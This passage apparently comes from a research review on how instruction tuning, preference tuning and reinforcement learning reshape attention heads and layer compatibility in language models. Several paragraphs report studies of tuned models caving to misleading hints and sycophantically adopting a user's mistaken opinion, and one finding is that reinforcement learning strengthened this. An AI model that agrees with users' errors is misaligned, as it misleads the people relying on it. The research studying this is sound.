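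In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers added an average of 2.44 logits when they followed tuned early layers, but only 0.76 when they followed base ones. The difference, $C$, averaged 1.68 logits and was positive in every pair. The tuned late layers' effect was about a third as large with base early layers as with tuned ones.

Further training doesn't always have this result. OpenMath2 is a useful control, since it shares its Llama-3.1-8B base with several of the instruction-tuned models but specialises in mathematics. On mathematical prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when run on top of the base model's early layers and 3.28 when run on top of its own. Fine-tuning can therefore have a large effect in the late layers while leaving them fully compatible with the base model's early layers.

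Zhou also continued pre-training the Llama base on code and on biomedical text. Both versions became almost 5 percent better at predicting text in their domain, but $C$ was close to zero on general prompts (−0.002 and 0.018) and reached only 0.28 for the biomedical model on biomedical prompts. This seems to conflict with the large shift in translation heads that Zhang and colleagues found after continued pre-training, but heads can change in importance while early and late layers stay compatible. The two experiments also used different data, and Zhou trained small adapters.

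A positive $C$ likewise doesn't contradict the evidence that heads persist through instruction tuning. The method treats more than half the network as one block, so it can't show whether tuning replaced the heads in that block or only altered their outputs. It also selects positions where tuning has changed the answer, so there would be nothing to measure if both models answered 云 to the cloud prompt. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the effect was only 56 percent as large. Still, the result shows that a tuned model's later layers may respond differently to a base model's activations than to the tuned model's own.

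### Recognising a request and carrying it out

To answer the cloud prompt, a model has to recognise a request for a Chinese translation and then map "cloud" to 云. Instruction tuning usually includes little translation, so it could change how the model recognises the request while barely changing the mapping.

The results on caving fit this idea. Most base models that Gupta and colleagues tested already caved on plain prompts. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with misleading hints, raised caving on chat prompts to at least the level of a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Without any training, placing eight unrelated chat turns before the question raised the rate from 22 to 69 percent on one set of items. The same eight texts without chat roles did not make the base model more responsive to hints. The heads that follow hints already existed,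 and a small amount of training or context brought them into use in the chat format.

If translation works similarly, a base model that fails to translate when given a chat request may already have all the heads required. Tuning would then mostly connect chat requests to those heads. This would also fit Sia and colleagues' finding that tuning made translation more robust when they hid the examples but left the instruction visible.

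A controlled experiment shows that the way a request is phrased can matter separately from the answer. Zhou fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to give answers as plain text, as JSON, as XML or spelled backwards. Some copies learned this from ordinary instructions and others from made-up codes such as "::DAX::", with identical answers and training settings. Nearly all outputs had the requested form in both cases, but $C$ was 5.6 logits higher with the codes than with ordinary instructions in Qwen and 4.2 higher in Llama. The difference was positive in all six paired runs.

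Learning to interpret a new request can therefore make the late layers depend more on the early ones, even when the answers are the same. This supports the first half of the idea, that training can change recognition separately, but it provides little evidence about the second half because the experiment didn't identify the components that produce the answers.

Some models also separate the two jobs by depth. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies tuned models that adopt a user's mistaken opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a few heads before layer 17 bring the opinion to the final position, and heads from layer 17 onwards retrieve an answer. When the researchers swapped the labels of two answers without stating any opinion, the late heads still mattered but the early ones hardly did. Removing a small set of the early heads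 eliminated most of the agreement and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. According to Gupta and colleagues, this work also found that tuning strengthens the heads that carry the opinion. In that case, tuning amplified a signal that steers an existing process for retrieving answers.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for the instruction itself inside the base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of OLMo-2. They used pairs of tasks with the same input, such as giving the comparative or the antonym of an adjective. To test where a model stores the instruction, they:

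1. ran the full prompt and saved the internal state at the last token of the instruction;
2. ran the adjective alone, preceded by a meaningless filler token;
3. replaced the filler's state with the saved one and checked whether the correct answer rose in the model's ranking.

Patching had an effect, especially when two layers were patched together. The combined effect was often greater than the sum of the separate effects, so patching one layer or head at a time may underestimate how much each contributes to recognising a task. A simple classifier could also tell the tasks apart from the model's internal states with over 98 percent accuracy.

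Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the base model already forms these summaries of the task, but that the summaries can select the right circuit only after instruction tuning. This closely matches the proposed distinction, but the evidence for the second claim is thin. It comes from tracing each head's strongest attention in one-billion-parameter models, without an intervention. The heads on the traced paths were nearly the same across tasks in the first four layers and differed later, which fits the idea of a task summary selecting a circuit. But they also report that these paths started mainly at the end of the instruction across model versions, so it is unclear what tuning added.

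One result suggests that tuning may change even task recognition very little. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares "lexical task heads", heads linked to representations of the task in words, in base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The heads largely overlap between the two versions and have comparable causal effects. Tuning may therefore make models better at responding to requests without changing which heads represent the task, perhaps by changing the input those heads receive.

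There is less evidence that the mapping stays intact. The best is Prakash and colleagues' finding that the heads for tracking objects in boxes kept their roles after training on conversations. The layer-exchange results don't settle the question, because the tuned late layers changed predictions even when stacked on the base model's early layers. Those changes could reflect how the model chooses an answer as well as how it recognizes the request.

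If instruction tuning mainly changes how a model recognises a task, then in translation it should change heads that attend to the instruction or the language name more than heads that link each translated word to its source. To test this, researchers could give the base and tuned models several example translations and the first half of a correct translation, which would make the task clear to both, and compare which heads each model needs to produce the next word. They could then repeat the comparison at the start of a translation requested in chat format. If the models used the same heads mid-translation but different ones at the start of the chat translation, tuning would mainly have changed task recognition.

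The separation is unlikely to be perfect, because the language heads that Lasnier and colleagues found both help a model recognise what the user wants and are needed throughout the translation.

### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Few studies have looked separately at how preference tuning affects attention heads. Zhou measured $C$ for the successive versions of Tülu 3 and found 0.46 after SFT, 1.73 after preference tuning and 2.20 after reinforcement learning, so the dependence between early and late layers may keep growing after SFT. However, each version first disagrees with the base model at different places, so the three values don't come from the same predictions. Zhou also warns against attributing each increase to the stage that preceded it.

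Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after the last training stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In 12 of 13 tests on Tülu 3 and OLMo-2, a misleading hint raised the probability of the wrong answer more after this stage than before it. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model, whose weights had changed only 1/45 as much as those of the 8-billion-parameter model.

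When the hint was a suggested answer, exchanging attention patterns in six middle layers moved each model 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other's level. In Tülu, some random sets of layers did as well, but all of them included a layer with a head already known to be important. When the researchers excluded that layer, no new random set moved the effect by as much as 30 percent. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have changed how strongly the hint reached an existing circuit. The researchers did not search for new heads in this experiment, so they can't rule them out.

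*Thinking Sparks!* reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning adds new heads to circuits, though fewer than SFT. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. New heads entered the circuit and dropped out again as the reward rose and fell, and few were left at the end. One circuit had a single new head after 2,500 training steps, and strengthening that head in the base model changed scores only slightly. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, many more heads appeared after step 500.

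The evidence that these heads are new is weak, because the researchers used different text to find the circuits before and after training. For the base model, the main prompt contained the start of its own answer, and the comparison prompt contained the start of the reasoning model's answer. For the reasoning model, they reversed the two. A head that responds to phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem" could therefore seem new even if training had not changed it.

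*Thinking Sparks!* also found that a model's circuit can change without any training. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without written-out reasoning, using the same weights, and switching the reasoning off brought many more heads into the circuit. Some of the heads thought to be new after reinforcement learning also seem to have mattered before it. When the researchers halved the outputs of one group of these heads in the base model, its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, fell from 13.3 to 3.3 percent. The difference is only three problems, but it suggests that training strengthened or redirected heads the model was already using.

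The removal tests also gave mixed results. They used models trained on a stronger reasoning model's worked solutions, in which about two-thirds of the base circuit's heads remained active. Removing some of the new heads from the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its 2024 AIME score from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a difference of one problem. A similar removal in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 percent. Removing about ten heads that had appeared during SFT often brought scores close to zero. But removing heads found with trivia questions had the same effect in the smaller model, so a collapse doesn't show that a head specialises in reasoning.

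Reinforcement learning for reasoning is also an imperfect guide to models such as Tower+ and TranslateGemma, whose developers rewarded translation itself. Rewarding translation could affect the circuit more like SFT on translation pairs does. Mapping the translation heads immediately before and after each kind of reinforcement learning would show whether their effects differ.
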